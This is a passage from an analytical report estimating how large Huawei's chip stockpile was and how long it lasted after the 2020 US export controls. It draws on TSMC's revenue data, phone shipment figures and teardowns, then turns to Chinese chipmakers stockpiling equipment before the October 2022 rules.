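Many base stations have three antenna panels, each covering a third of the surrounding area, so three chips per station is a reasonable guess. But Huawei had already used some of the 2 million chips by September 2020, and it needed others for customers abroad. The remaining chips could plausibly have lasted through 2021 at three per station, but that is doubtful at six.

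Tiangang also shows why base stations were the easier business to protect. Even at an assumed price of $100 each, 2 million chips would have cost Huawei only $200 million. Other parts still ran short, and Bloomberg's sources said Huawei had to use less sophisticated Chinese substitutes for some secondary components. The sources said these could make its base stations use more electricity, and that Huawei promised to pay operators for part of the extra power.

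### The Kirin 9000

On 7 August Richard Yu, the head of Huawei's consumer business, said production of its high-end Kirin phone processors would end on 15 September. TSMC made the newest of them, the 5nm Kirin 9000, for the Mate 40, which Huawei launched in October.

Huawei did not publish the number of Kirin 9000 chips it had stockpiled. The usual estimate is about 10 million, enough for half a year. It came from an unnamed telecoms expert in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, on 6 September. Peter Richardson of Counterpoint repeated the estimate and pointed out that Huawei also needed every other part of the phone in the same quantity, which he called "no small task".

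The estimate that 10 million processors would last half a year applies only to the Mate 40, an expensive model, and assumes sales of about 1.7 million a month. At its 2019 rate of about 20 million phones of all kinds a month, Huawei would have used that many processors in about two weeks.

TSMC's results make the estimate of 10 million Kirin 9000s believable, but not a stock several times as large. The company began selling 5nm chips in the third quarter of 2020, according to Zhu (2021), and they made up 8 percent of its wafer revenue that quarter, or a little under $1 billion. That includes the processor for Apple's new iPhones. At an assumed $40 each, 10 million Kirin 9000s would have cost $400 million, leaving more than half of the 5nm revenue for Apple. At the same price, 25 million would have accounted for all of it.

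TSMC would have struggled to make many more Kirin chips in any case. It had to start every wafer for them by mid-May, when its 5nm production was still new, and it said in July that the pandemic had delayed deliveries of some 5nm machines.

### Memory and other parts

Huawei had more time to buy memory than processors, because the May rule did not cover memory that other firms had designed. No good public count exists of what it bought. If it had kept ordering 50% more than it needed, as Nikkei Asian Review's source described in May, it would have added two months' supply between mid-May and mid-September. It may have bought much faster after 17 August, when the September cutoff became clear, but by then it could get only what suppliers had in stock or nearly finished.

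Other companies were also buying early that summer, so chip companies' total sales are a poor guide to Huawei's purchases. CLSA's Sebastian Hou said on TSMC's July call that many Chinese companies were stockpiling for fear of sanctions, and that firms everywhere were holding more parts because of the pandemic. In October, on TSMC's *Q3 2020 Earnings Call* (2020), he said other phone makers were buying aggressively because they assumed Huawei would be "dead next year". Those firms wanted parts so that they could take over Huawei's customers. An unusually good quarter for a memory maker could therefore have come from Huawei's stockpiling, its rivals' expansion, or both.

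Figures for Taiwan's exports to China have the same weakness. They combine all Taiwanese companies' sales to all customers in China, which total more than $100 billion a year. TSMC's accounts are much more useful because they give its sales to its largest customers.

### What TSMC sold to Huawei

TSMC reports its sales to any customer that provides at least a tenth of its revenue, without naming the customer. In 2020 "Customer B" bought chips worth NT$167.4 billion (about $5.6 billion), up from NT$152.9 billion in 2019. (Huawei's inventory at the end of 2019 was coincidentally 167.4 billion yuan.) Customer B is almost certainly Huawei, which Caixin's *TSMC Cuts Off Computer Chip Sales to Huawei Under U.S. Sanctions* (2020) identified as TSMC's second-largest customer.

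Huawei's purchases from TSMC rose only 9 percent from 2019 to 2020, but TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei on 15 September 2020. Huawei therefore spent more in eight and a half months than in all of 2019. Its average monthly purchases rose 55 percent, from NT$12.7 billion to NT$19.7 billion.

If Huawei had kept buying at its 2019 rate until the cutoff, it would have spent NT$108 billion. It spent NT$59 billion (about $2 billion) more than that, equal to between four and five months of its 2019 purchases. The extra spending is a rough estimate of what Huawei added to its stock of TSMC-made chips in 2020. The true figure could be higher, because Huawei was already stockpiling in 2019 and so bought more than it needed that year. It could also be lower, because Huawei was moving to newer, more expensive chips, so some of the extra spending paid for better chips rather than more of them.

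TSMC's sales to Chinese customers also show when the buying sped up. TSMC counts customers by the country of their headquarters. Each year's fourth-quarter share comes from Zhu, and those for the second and third quarters of 2020 come from Bruce Lu, a Goldman Sachs analyst who cited them on the October call.

| Quarter | TSMC's revenue (NT$ billion) | Share from Chinese customers | Sales to Chinese customers (NT$ billion) |
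|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2019 | 317.2 | 22% | 70 |
| Q2 2020 | 310.7 | 22% | 68 |
| Q3 2020 | 356.4 | 23% | 82 |
| Q4 2020 | 361.5 | 6% | 22 |

Chinese customers accounted for 17 percent of TSMC's 2020 revenue, or about NT$228 billion, according to the company. Subtracting Customer B leaves about NT$60 billion for all other Chinese customers, or NT$15 billion a quarter. If they bought at a similar rate in late 2019, Huawei was already buying about NT$55 billion a quarter by then, well above its 2019 average of NT$38 billion. That would mean most of the acceleration had happened about half a year before the May rule, which fits the report that TSMC began making more Tiangang chips in late 2019.

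Sales to Chinese customers rose by another NT$14 billion, or just under $500 million, between the second and third quarters of 2020. Huawei could receive chips for only the first two and a half months of the third quarter, so its deliveries sped up before the deadline. Even so, Lu said he was surprised that the Chinese share had risen so little. The rule probably explains the small increase, since TSMC had been unable to start new wafers for Huawei since May.

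News reports disagreed about how much Huawei had contributed to TSMC's record third quarter. A source in Global Times' *TSMC reports 36% net profit jump in Q3* (2020) had "no doubt" that Huawei's orders had lifted the results. Bloomberg's *TSMC Third-Quarter Sales Surge to Record Amid Jump in Orders* (2020) named Apple among the causes. TSMC's revenue rose by NT$46 billion from the second quarter, and Chinese customers, including Huawei, accounted for about 30 percent of the increase.

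Huawei's stockpiling and its subsequent loss as a customer are barely visible in TSMC's total revenue. TSMC reported that sales fell by NT$8.3 billion from September to October, much less than Huawei had been spending each month. In the fourth quarter, TSMC's revenue reached a record with almost no sales to Huawei, because other customers had taken over its fab capacity. North American companies provided 73 percent of revenue, up from 59 percent a year earlier.

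### Huawei's cash

Huawei's cash flow fell by 61.5 percent in 2020, to $5.4 billion from an implied total of about $14 billion in 2019. Barrett (2021), in *Huawei’s plan to stockpile chips didn’t pay off*, blamed the rush to buy chips.

Purchases from TSMC can explain little of the $8.6 billion. Huawei paid TSMC only about $500 million more in 2020 than in 2019, because it bought heavily before the September cutoff and nothing after it. If chips were the main cause, most of the money must have gone to other suppliers, such as memory makers. At Huawei's 2019 rate of spending, the full $8.6 billion would have bought about five months' worth of chips, on top of what it bought that year.

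Chip purchases probably do not account for all of the fall in Huawei's cash flow in 2020. Cash flow also falls when customers pay late, or when a company pays its suppliers sooner or spends more on research. A large stockpile does not always show up as weak cash flow, either. In 2019 Huawei's inventory grew by about $10 billion, but the company brought in $14 billion of cash. The fall in 2020 is consistent with very heavy buying, but it is a poor measure of how many chips Huawei had in stock when the shipments stopped.

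## How long Huawei's chips lasted, 2020 to 2023

TSMC could no longer ship chips to Huawei from 15 September 2020, and no Chinese foundry could yet replace it. Any advanced HiSilicon chip in a new Huawei product almost certainly came from stock until August 2023, when Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor made by SMIC. Those three years are the best available test of a chip stockpile. Huawei had nearly run out of phone processors by the middle of 2022, even though it had cut its phone output by more than two thirds. Its network business lost little revenue over the same period.

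### Phone shipments

Huawei's phone shipments fell as soon as the cutoff took effect. In the fourth quarter of 2020 they were 41 percent lower than a year earlier, according to Counterpoint Research. In China they fell from 33.3 million to 18.8 million, according to Canalys' *China smartphone market declines 11% in 2020*. Nicole Peng of Canalys said in Inside Telecom's *China smartphone market declines by 11% in 2020, Huawei hit hard* that shipments there had fallen "despite the huge demand". She told The Express Tribune that with enough parts Huawei could have sold another 30 to 40 million phones that year.

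This first fall suggests that Huawei was rationing its chips. It came only weeks after Huawei had taken its last deliveries, too early for the chips to have run out.

Figures from the research firm Omdia show that Huawei's shipments more than halved again in early 2021 (IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog, *Omdia and IDC*, 2021) and fell by a further third in the second quarter (Semiconductor Today, *Smartphone shipments grow 17.4% from 555.4 million in first-half 2020*, 2021). The table adds Honor's later shipments from Gizchina's *Global smartphone market ends 2021 with a 3.4% YoY growth* and both brands' 2022 figures from Display Daily's *Global Smartphone Shipments See 15.4% Fall from the Previous Year*. Huawei's numbers for late 2021 are approximate because they are calculated from its yearly total and a growth rate.

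| Quarter | Huawei (million phones) | Honor (million phones) |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2020 | 49.0 | in Huawei's total |
| Q4 2020 | 33.0 | in Huawei's total |
| Q1 2021 | 14.7 | 3.6 |
| Q2 2021 | 9.8 | 6.7 |
| Q3 2021 | about 5.8 | 14.5 |
| Q4 2021 | about 4.7 | 15.0 |
| Q3 2022 | 8.6 | about 14 |
| Q4 2022 | 7.5 | about 14 |

### The sale of Honor

Huawei sold Honor, its cheaper phone brand, to a consortium in November 2020 for more than $15 billion. The sale makes the decline in Huawei's phone shipments look steeper than it was. PhoneArena's *U.S. bans lead to a decline of over 81%* compared the 35 million phones Huawei shipped in 2021 with 188.5 million in 2020, but only the 2020 figure includes Honor. With Honor included in both years, shipments fell by 60 percent. Shipments of Huawei-branded phones seem to have fallen by 67 percent in the first half of 2021, since Omdia's growth rate for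 that period appears to exclude Honor from both years.

Honor's recovery is the best evidence that a lack of chips was holding Huawei back. The new company was free of the restrictions on Huawei, and its supply of components was resuming by early 2021, according to Canalys' *Apple takes global smartphone top spot as iPhone 12 demand surges*. During 2021 Honor's quarterly shipments quadrupled while Huawei's fell by about two thirds, although the two companies had shared suppliers, shops and customers until a few months before. The comparison is imperfect because Honor began the year with almost no parts, so its shipments started unusually low.

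The sale of Honor is weaker evidence that Huawei was running out. It left Huawei with fewer phones to supply, and Barrett reported that Neil Shah of Counterpoint thought this might make its stock of chips last a little longer. But Huawei had a good reason to sell even if it held plenty of processors, because Honor could buy new ones only under another owner. The sale doesn't show how many chips were left, though it suggests that Huawei did not expect to supply both brands for long.

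### Saving chips for expensive phones

Huawei put many of its remaining chips into expensive models. In the second quarter of 2021 it made 19 percent of the phones sold in China at a wholesale price of $400 or more, according to Counterpoint figures in Huawei Update's *Huawei ranked third in Q2 2022 China Premium Smartphone Market share*. Such phones were 31 percent of a market of about 74 million, so Huawei sold roughly 4.4 million of them. Canalys' *China smartphone market share Q221* ranked Huawei behind Honor, which shipped 6.9 million phones in China, so Huawei's total must have been lower than that. At least three fifths of Huawei's phones in China were therefore expensive, about twice the proportion in the whole market. This estimate combines two firms' data and could be off by several percentage points, but the gap is much larger than that.

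A year later Huawei's share of the expensive phones had dropped to 11 percent.

### When the Kirin chips ran out

Counterpoint estimates how many phone processors each chip designer ships, partly from the sales of individual phone models. HiSilicon's share of shipments was 16 percent in the second quarter of 2020, before the cutoff. It fell to 3 percent a year later, 0.4 percent in the second quarter of 2022 and zero in the third, according to Tech Wire Asia's *Huawei has ran out of chips for smartphones*. Counterpoint concluded in December 2022 that Huawei had used up its stock.

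These shares allow a rough estimate of the size of the stock. Sixteen percent of the 280 million phones shipped industry-wide in the second quarter of 2020 is 45 million, or 15 million processors a month. Between October 2020 and the end of 2021, Huawei shipped about 68 million phones, including Honor's in the first of those quarters. If all of them had Kirin processors, Huawei used four and a half months' supply at the earlier rate. The true number is probably lower, because some of the phones used MediaTek or Qualcomm chips. Even counting a few million more phones in early 2022, Huawei's stock of phone processors would probably have lasted less than five months at the old rate, and Huawei made it last about 20 months.

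This estimate agrees with TSMC's accounts, which suggest that Huawei's extra purchases in 2020 equalled four to five months of its normal buying. The agreement may be partly coincidence, since TSMC's figure measures spending and includes chips for base stations.

Counterpoint relied on sales data and enquiries among distributors and suppliers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Huawei has finally depleted its stockpile of advanced chips for smartphones* (2022). It did not count the chips in Huawei's warehouses. A share of zero means Huawei had almost stopped selling phones with Kirin chips, though it could still have kept some chips for repairs or other products.

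### A 2020 chip in a 2023 laptop

Huawei had kept some of its stockpiled chips. In late 2023 it began selling a laptop, the Qingyun L540, with a 5nm HiSilicon processor, the Kirin 9006C. SMIC had made the 7nm processor in a Huawei phone a few months before, and some observers believed that SMIC could now make 5nm chips.

The research firm TechInsights took the laptop apart and found that TSMC had made the chip. TechInsights' *Huawei Qingyun L540 Laptop* reported that the chip had the same wiring layers and came from the same process as the Kirin 9000, Huawei's last phone processor from TSMC. The chip was packaged in week 35 of 2020, which ended on 30 August, about two weeks before the cutoff, as Tom's Hardware noted. Bloomberg's *Huawei Teardown Shows 5nm Chip Made in Taiwan, Not China* (2024) treated the finding as ending speculation that SMIC had made the chip.

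The Kirin 9006C had been in stock for more than three years, over a year longer than Counterpoint's data suggest Huawei's phone chips lasted. The two findings are compatible because Counterpoint's data cover only phones. Nobody knows how many Kirin 9006Cs Huawei had, but a laptop that sells in small numbers might need only tens of thousands. The episode also shows that people can mistake an old chip in a new product for a technical advance until someone opens the case. Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that TechInsights later found TSMC dies in Huawei's AI processors too.

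### Base stations

Huawei's revenue from telecoms operators, which buy its network equipment, fell by only 7 percent in 2021, from 302.6 billion yuan to 281.5 billion, while its consumer revenue halved, according to Huawei's *2021 Annual Report*. Huawei later reorganised its figures, so its 2022 and 2023 revenue is not directly comparable, but the division that includes network equipment grew by 2 percent in 2023.

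Customers also kept signing contracts. Huawei's *Annual Report 2023* (2024) shows 91.4 billion yuan of agreed work still to deliver at the end of 2023, mostly in that division, up from 83.5 billion a year earlier. Revenue and contracts are only indirect evidence about chips, because operators also pay Huawei for software, installation and maintenance, and a company short of chips could keep much of that income for a while. But operators would have had little reason to sign new contracts if Huawei had stopped delivering equipment.

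In March 2021 Huawei's rotating chairman Ken Hu said that the company had enough chips for its corporate customers. Cha, in *Despite Semiconductor Chip Supply Shortage... Chinese Huawei "Stockpiled Enough for 2 Years*, took him to mean two years' supply. But Hu's words in that article are about two years of stockpiling, and Zhou (2021), in *Huawei has enough chips to serve enterprise clients*, also wrote that Huawei had spent heavily on chips over the previous two years. Two weeks later another rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said that the supply could not last indefinitely, as Chen reported. Analysts from the research firm LightCounting, who attended the event where Xu spoke, wrote in *April 2021 Huawei Analyst Summit 2021* (2021) that management had acknowledged the reserves would not last very long.

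The only physical evidence comes from Fomalhaut Techno Solutions, a Tokyo firm that takes electronics apart. In 2020 it opened a Huawei base station whose main processor was marked "Hi1382 TAIWAN", which pointed to TSMC. Kashio (2020), in *5G Base Station & Smartphone*, also identified Samsung memory and a Texas Instruments part in the signal-processing unit. Around the end of 2022 Fomalhaut opened a newer product, a 5G small cell (a low-power base station for a building or a busy street). Fomalhaut again found HiSilicon chips and thought that TSMC had made them before the ban, according to Li's *A teardown of Huawei's 5G Small Cell shows almost no dependence*.

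If Fomalhaut was right, the network stock lasted at least two years. But the firm was guessing about the chips' origin, and Li gives no packaging date like the one on the laptop chip. A small cell also needs fewer and simpler parts than a full base station, so Huawei might have been able to make small cells even after running short of parts for full base stations.

The small cell also shows that Huawei was changing its designs to need fewer American parts. It had no major American FPGA, the reconfigurable chip that Huawei had found hard to replace. Chinese parts made up 55 percent of the estimated production cost, nearly seven percentage points more than in the base stations of 2020, and American parts made up 1 percent. The chips that control power and process radio signals had Huawei's logo on them, but Fomalhaut could not tell who had made them. Replacing scarce parts would have let Huawei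 keep using its stored processors.

### Why a few million chips were enough

Huawei's base-station chips lasted longer than its phone chips mostly because it needed far fewer of them. At three Tiangang chips per base station, as assumed earlier, the reported stock of 2 million would have lasted almost two years in China. At its 2019 rate of phone production, Huawei would have used 2 million processors in three days.

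To supply its phones at that rate for two years, Huawei would have needed about 480 million processors. Even at an assumed average price of $20 each, they would have cost $9.6 billion, far more than the roughly $5.6 billion Huawei paid TSMC for all kinds of chips in 2020. TSMC would also have had to find the capacity to make them. Huawei could stockpile enough chips for years of base station production, but only enough for months of phone production, which it could then extend by selling fewer phones.

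The longer replacement cycle of base stations also helped, because old chips cost Huawei fewer customers there than in phones.

### What the inventories show

Huawei's yearly accounts may not be a direct record of the stock running down. The months of cover in the table are Huawei's raw materials and work in progress divided by its average monthly cost of goods sold that year.

| Billion yuan at year-end | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
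|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw materials | 58.5 | 89.2 | 91.6 | 87.7 | 73.4 |
| Manufacturing work in progress | 27.1 | 24.9 | 23.2 | 28.8 | 34.5 |
| Finished goods | 52.2 | 34.4 | 30.6 | 29.0 | 28.6 |
| Other items | 29.6 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 17.8 | 18.0 |
| Total | 167.4 | 167.7 | 161.3 | 163.3 | 154.6 |
| Cost of goods sold in the year | n/a | 460.0 | 250.9 | 271.4 | 282.7 |
| Months of cover | n/a | 3.0 | 5.5 | 5.1 | 4.6 |

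Huawei's total inventory barely changed in 2020, but raw materials grew by 30.7 billion yuan, or about $4.7 billion, while finished goods and other items shrank. This fits Eric Xu's account in *Moving Forward Through Times of Uncertainty* (April 2021), which attributed the low cash flow in 2020 to a strategy "to stockpile in bulk".

Between the end of 2020 and the end of 2021, Huawei's months of cover almost doubled because it was selling much less, while the value of its parts hardly changed. Huawei used up most of its Kirin phone processors in that time, yet the value of its raw materials rose slightly, so it must have been buying other parts. The accounts therefore can't show when any particular chip ran out.

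Huawei's stock of raw materials fell most in 2023, by 14.2 billion yuan, after its phone processors had already run out. A rise in work in progress offset about 40 percent of that fall, perhaps because Huawei was building phones around SMIC's new processor. It may also have felt safe holding fewer parts once it had more suppliers in China, and the accounts fit either explanation.

Huawei's write-downs help show how much of its stock it could not use. It wrote down 11.3 billion yuan of inventory in 2020, about $1.7 billion and three times the amount in 2019, and again cited the US restrictions. It wrote down another 6.2 billion yuan in 2022 but did not give that explanation. Some of the fall in reported inventory therefore came from lower valuations rather than use.

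### Predictions and outcomes

Between June 2020 and March 2021, analysts made many forecasts of how long Huawei's chips would last. In June, analysts interviewed by Caixin expected Huawei's extra orders to meet its needs until the end of the year. In August, Brady Wang of Counterpoint warned that Huawei would lose the 5G market "very fast" without TSMC (Barrett, 2020). In September, Paul Triolo of Eurasia Group told Chan (2020), in *‘A real uphill battle’*, that the phone chips would run out early in 2021 and that the network chips might last a little longer. He also cited an estimate that Huawei could make only 50 million phones in 2021. Counterpoint expected the stock to run out in March or April (Fortune, 2020). By the end of March 2021, Shah expected it to run out that quarter or the next.

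| Date | Prediction | Source | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Stock lasts at least until the end of 2020 | Caixin | Correct, but phone processors lasted until about mid-2022 |
| August 2020 | Huawei loses the 5G market "very fast" | Barrett | Revenue from operators fell 7 percent in 2021 |
| September 2020 | About 10 million Kirin 9000s last half a year | Global Times | Huawei was still selling a version of the chip in late 2023 |
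| September 2020 | Phone chips run out early in 2021 | Chan | More than a year too early |
| September 2020 | Huawei makes 50 million phones in 2021 | Chan | 35 million |
| September 2020 | Base-station chips last "a little bit longer" | Chan | Probably two years or more |
| October 2020 | Stock runs out by March or April 2021 | Fortune | More than a year too early |
| October 2020 | The Mate 40 is the last Kirin phone | Fortune | Wrong: the Mate 60 Pro of August 2023 also has a Kirin |
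| March 2021 | Stock runs out by the end of June 2021 | Barrett | About a year too early |
| March 2021 | Some $30 billion of phone revenue could disappear in 2021 | Barrett | All consumer revenue fell by about $37 billion, partly because of the Honor sale |

The forecasts of when the phone chips would run out were all too early, but the analysts didn't necessarily underestimate the stock. Huawei made fewer phones than Triolo expected and had processors for longer, which would make sense if he was about right on the size of the stock and Huawei used it more slowly. Shah's forecast of lost revenue was reasonably good because selling fewer phones made the chips last longer but still reduced revenue.

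Triolo also thought that no Chinese foundry could come to Huawei's rescue. That was true for almost three years.

### What kept Huawei selling phones

Besides its stockpile, Huawei had chips from American companies that the US government licensed to supply it. Its P50 phones of 2021 used a version of Qualcomm's Snapdragon 888 without 5G. Intel and AMD had reportedly obtained licences by September 2020, according to RCR Wireless News' *Huawei has enough stock of chips for its telco business*.

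These purchases explain why phone shipments recovered in 2022 as the Kirins ran out. Huawei shipped about 16 million phones in the second half of that year, when HiSilicon's share was already zero. Its fourth-quarter shipments were 60 percent higher than a year earlier. Nearly all of these phones must have had other companies' processors, probably mostly Qualcomm's. The stockpile accounts for some of the 2021 sales but almost none of the 2022 recovery.

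Huawei's next recovery in phones came from newly made chips. In August 2023 it released the Mate 60 Pro, which had a 7nm processor made by SMIC. Huawei gained market share that quarter while world phone sales were at their lowest third-quarter level in a decade, according to Counterpoint figures in IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Counterpoint Research* (2023). Its stored phone processors had all but run out more than a year before the release, so they did not last until a Chinese replacement was ready. Qualcomm's chips filled most of the gap.

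### Time gained and markets lost

Stockpiling arguably gave Huawei time to build a Chinese supply chain. According to Nikkei Asia's *Inside Huawei's mission to boost China's tech prowess*, a special Huawei task force helped SiEn, a little-known chipmaker that later began test production at 14nm. Huawei also supported the memory maker SwaySure and kept HiSilicon's designers at work, although no foundry would make their chips. It spent 142.7 billion yuan on research in 2021, slightly more than in 2020, while its revenue fell by 29 percent.

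Stored network chips helped pay for this by protecting the operator business, but Huawei also had other sources of money. It attributed its higher profit in 2021 mainly to selling parts of its business, and it continued to receive instalments for Honor until 2023. Without the stockpile, Huawei would have been poorer and would probably have had to cut some research, but it might well have survived.

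Barrett disagreed in March 2021, arguing that stockpiling had done little for Huawei's phone sales. Later figures mostly support him. By the second quarter of 2021, Huawei had dropped out of China's five largest phone brands for the first time in over seven years. Overseas, the stored processors could not make up for the loss of Google's apps. The stockpile slowed the decline of Huawei's phone business but did not prevent it. The argument that stockpiling gave Huawei time is much stronger for network equipment, where the company kept most of its customers until new sources of chips appeared.

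Huawei's losses in the Chinese phone market were temporary. By the second quarter of 2026, Huawei and Apple led that market, and each had increased its shipments by about a fifth in a year, according to IDC (2026). Huawei recovered using newly made chips, but equipment bought earlier had helped to produce them. SMIC made the Mate 60 Pro's processor partly with American machines that it had obtained before the US ban of October 2022, according to people familiar with the matter cited by Fortune (2024).

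## Chipmakers begin to stock machines and parts, 2020 to mid-2023

In 2020 the US government cut off Huawei's chip supply by controlling the American machines that foundries used to make its chips. Chinese foundries depended on the same machines, so they had reason to fear being next. SMIC, the most advanced of them, had Huawei as its biggest client and relied heavily on American, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers. People in the industry told Nikkei that SMIC had been on high alert since the start of 2020, when word spread of the coming rule on Huawei's suppliers, according to KrASIA's *China's SMIC stockpiles chip equipment to counter US restrictions*.

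YMTC, a flash memory maker, had begun preparing even earlier. In 2019, more than 800 people at the company and its suppliers were working to replace its American equipment, although no significant US control applied to YMTC at the time, as CSIS notes.

### The restrictions on SMIC

On 25 September 2020 the US Commerce Department wrote to SMIC's American suppliers that they would need licences to sell it certain equipment, citing an "unacceptable risk" of military use. Earlier that year, the department had told companies applying for such licences that they did not need them, according to Fox Business' *U.S. tightens exports to China's chipmaker SMIC, citing risk of military use*.

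The US Commerce Department put SMIC and ten related companies on the Entity List on 18 December. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020) required a licence for all goods covered by US export rules. The bureau would normally refuse licences for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10nm or below, including EUV machines, and would consider everything else case by case. SMIC mostly made older kinds of chip, and a Commerce official called the limit a "forward-looking technology redline", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 77 Entities to Entity List, Including China's SMIC* (2020). The official said SMIC would certainly need an American tool to mass-produce chips at 10nm.

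The law firm Hughes Hubbard's *Commerce Adds Seventy-Seven Parties to Export Blacklist* pointed out that the rule did not specify which items were uniquely required for advanced chips. Many machines can work at several nodes, so SMIC could not be sure which of its orders would get a licence. It therefore had a reason to buy early, even for its older production lines.

### Machines, spare parts and chemicals

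By the time of the September letter, SMIC had already ordered more than it needed for 2020, according to several of Nikkei's sources. The orders included machines for etching, lithography, wafer cleaning and testing. One source, an employee of an American toolmaker, said SMIC had ordered more machines than its current expansion plans required. The toolmaker had shipped some of them and no longer knew whether it could ship the rest. The employee was well placed to know about the orders, but might not have known all of SMIC's plans. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, had previously denied that the company was buying more because of a possible US clampdown.

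SMIC also bought more than a year's supply of parts that need regular replacement. It was setting up a shared reserve and central warehouse with other Chinese chipmakers. A shared reserve makes sense for parts that seldom fail, because a few spares can cover several fabs that use the same machines. Some chipmakers had stored several years' worth of certain supplies from Applied Materials, according to Nikkei's *SMIC to conduct production line trial while Yangtze Memory raises localization target*.

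For a firm that fears losing its suppliers' service, spare parts matter more than extra machines. Suppose a fab has 100 etching machines and buys ten more to store. The extra machines could later raise its etching capacity by a tenth, but if the fab runs out of a part that every machine needs, all 110 will eventually stop. SMIC had more than a hundred DUV lithography machines by early 2023, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions*, and these machines needed regular replacement parts from ASML, Nikon or Canon.

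Chinese chipmakers had the most reason to store American parts. According to Bernstein, US companies held more than 80 percent of the market for several kinds of machine, including those for conductor etching and wafer inspection. David and Stewart found that even in 2023 the United States was the largest source of China's imports of chipmaking machine parts.

Stocking chemicals and blank wafers was less urgent because most suppliers were Japanese or European. The research firm TrendForce expected the 2020 restrictions to affect these suppliers less than American toolmakers, according to Electronics360. Japanese companies made most of the world's photoresist, which governments had still not restricted in early 2023.

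Stored parts and machines are also of little use without the toolmakers' engineers. In 2021, the South China Morning Post's *Is China a sucker for spending billions on foreign semiconductor equipment?* gave the example of Fujian Jinhua, a memory start-up with $5.65 billion of state money for a new fab and the latest tools. A US blacklisting "basically shut down" the company, according to Caixin's *China Hoards American Chips Amid Fears of Tech Cutoff* (2019).

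### What China imported

China's imports of chipmaking equipment grew by at least 20 percent in 2020 and by more than 40 percent in 2021. The figures below are David and Stewart's, and from 2020 on they are within about 1 percent of the exports that supplier countries reported.

| Year | China's imports of chipmaking equipment |
|---|---|
| 2019 | about $22 billion |
| 2020 | $26.9 billion |
| 2021 | $38.6 billion |
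| 2022 | $35.0 billion |

Japan was the largest supplier. Its shipments rose from less than $6 billion in 2019 to $7.0 billion in 2020 and about $10 billion a year in 2021 and 2022. The United States exported $6.8 billion in 2021, a figure that again excludes American firms' sales through third countries.

In early 2021 Bloomberg described the 2020 increase as a step by China to protect itself from a widening American ban. Bloomberg counted almost $32 billion of imports, 20 percent more than in 2019, in an analysis that Caixin republished as *China Stockpiles Chips and Chipmaking Machines to Resist U.S* (2021). This total is probably higher than David and Stewart's because it includes machines for making flat panel displays, which they left out.

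An increase of a fifth is weak evidence of stockpiling, because China's purchases had grown much faster in 2018, from $16.4 billion to more than $26 billion on a count similar to Bloomberg's. SMIC was under no US restriction then, and the most likely cause of the growth was a wave of new fabs. In October 2019 the Chinese government also set up a $29 billion fund to invest in the chip industry, which would have raised machine purchases in 2020 and 2021 even without any threat from the US.

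Chinese analysts in Global Times' *China may raise imports of chipmaking machines to expedite localization* (2021) expected the stockpiling of chips to end soon but thought machine imports might keep growing, because China was trying to make more of its own chips. Machine imports did rise that year, by another $11.7 billion.

### Second-hand machines

In February 2021 Japanese dealers told the newspaper Nihon Keizai that used chipmaking equipment cost 20 percent more than a year before, according to Asia Business Daily's *Used Semiconductor Equipment Prices Soar 20% in One Year Amid US-China Conflict*. Prices of some machines, including those for lithography, had more than tripled. Thubron reported in *China turns to Japan for semiconductor equipment, avoiding US restrictions*, citing Nikkei, that nearly 90 percent of the used machines were going to China and that some once-worthless machines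 were selling for almost $1 million.

A year later, dealers said used lithography machines had doubled in price over two years and a few items cost five times as much as before, according to KrASIA's *Red-hot Chinese chip investment fuels boom in used equipment*.

Nihon Keizai attributed the boom to demand from Chinese companies that could not easily get new machines because of US restrictions, and to the pandemic's demand for televisions and laptops. The pandemic probably explains more of it. The shortage was worst for machines that process 200mm wafers, an old size still commonly used to make chips for cars and appliances, and US rules hardly restricted those machines. Buyers also had reason to pay the high prices for used machines, which arrived in about a month, when new ones took a year to a year and a half.

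At least one Chinese company bought equipment to meet demand rather than to stockpile it. Ningbo Chipex Semiconductor had 30 wafer probe stations, which test chips before packaging, and bought 20 more in 2021. An engineer there told Global Times that orders had doubled in a year and that the company urgently needed to produce more.

### The world chip shortage

Chipmakers worldwide bought more machines between 2020 and 2022 because the pandemic had raised demand for electronics and left carmakers short of chips. The industry association SEMI reports equipment sales by destination, so its figures for China include sales to foreign companies' plants there.

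| Equipment sales, billion dollars | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | Change, 2019 to 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 13.4 | 18.7 | 29.6 | 28.3 | +120% |
| South Korea | 10.0 | 16.1 | 25.0 | 21.5 | +150% |
| Taiwan | 17.1 | 17.2 | 24.9 | 26.8 | +46% |
| World | 59.8 | 71.2 | 102.6 | 107.6 | +72% |

China's purchases of chipmaking equipment more than doubled in two years, but South Korea's grew even faster, from a low starting point in 2019. South Korean chipmakers had no comparable reason to fear losing access to American machines for their factories at home. In 2021 alone, equipment sales rose by 58 percent in China, 55 percent in South Korea and 45 percent in Taiwan.

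Equipment sales outside China were 13 percent above their 2019 level in 2020 and 58 percent above it in 2021. If sales to China had grown at the same pace, they would have totaled about $36 billion over the two years. They actually totaled $48 billion, so by this rough estimate the shortage leaves about $12 billion, or a quarter of the total, unexplained. Stockpiling and the state-funded fabs are both possible explanations.

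China's purchases were growing unusually fast even before the controls. CSIS measured the three big American toolmakers' revenue growth and found that China's lead goes back to 2016, two years before the ZTE ban. Still, an executive at Lam Research, one of the three, said in August 2024 that Chinese customers had been stocking inventory for several years. So some of the $12 billion was probably stockpiling, but nobody has shown that most of it was.

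SMIC had plenty of work for new machines during the shortage, as it used 99 to 100 percent of its capacity in the second half of 2021. In its letter to shareholders for that year, the company called the shortage and the demand for Chinese-made chips "a rare opportunity" (SMIC, 2022).

### The rules of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the US government extended its controls on chipmaking tools from a few companies to China as a whole. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) set limits for three kinds of chip:

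| Kind of chip | A fab came under the rule if it made |
|---|---|
| Logic chips, such as processors | Chips at 16nm or 14nm and below with three-dimensional transistors |
| DRAM, a computer's working memory | Chips with a half-pitch (half the spacing of the circuit lines) of 18nm or less |
| NAND, flash memory for storage | Chips with 128 layers or more |

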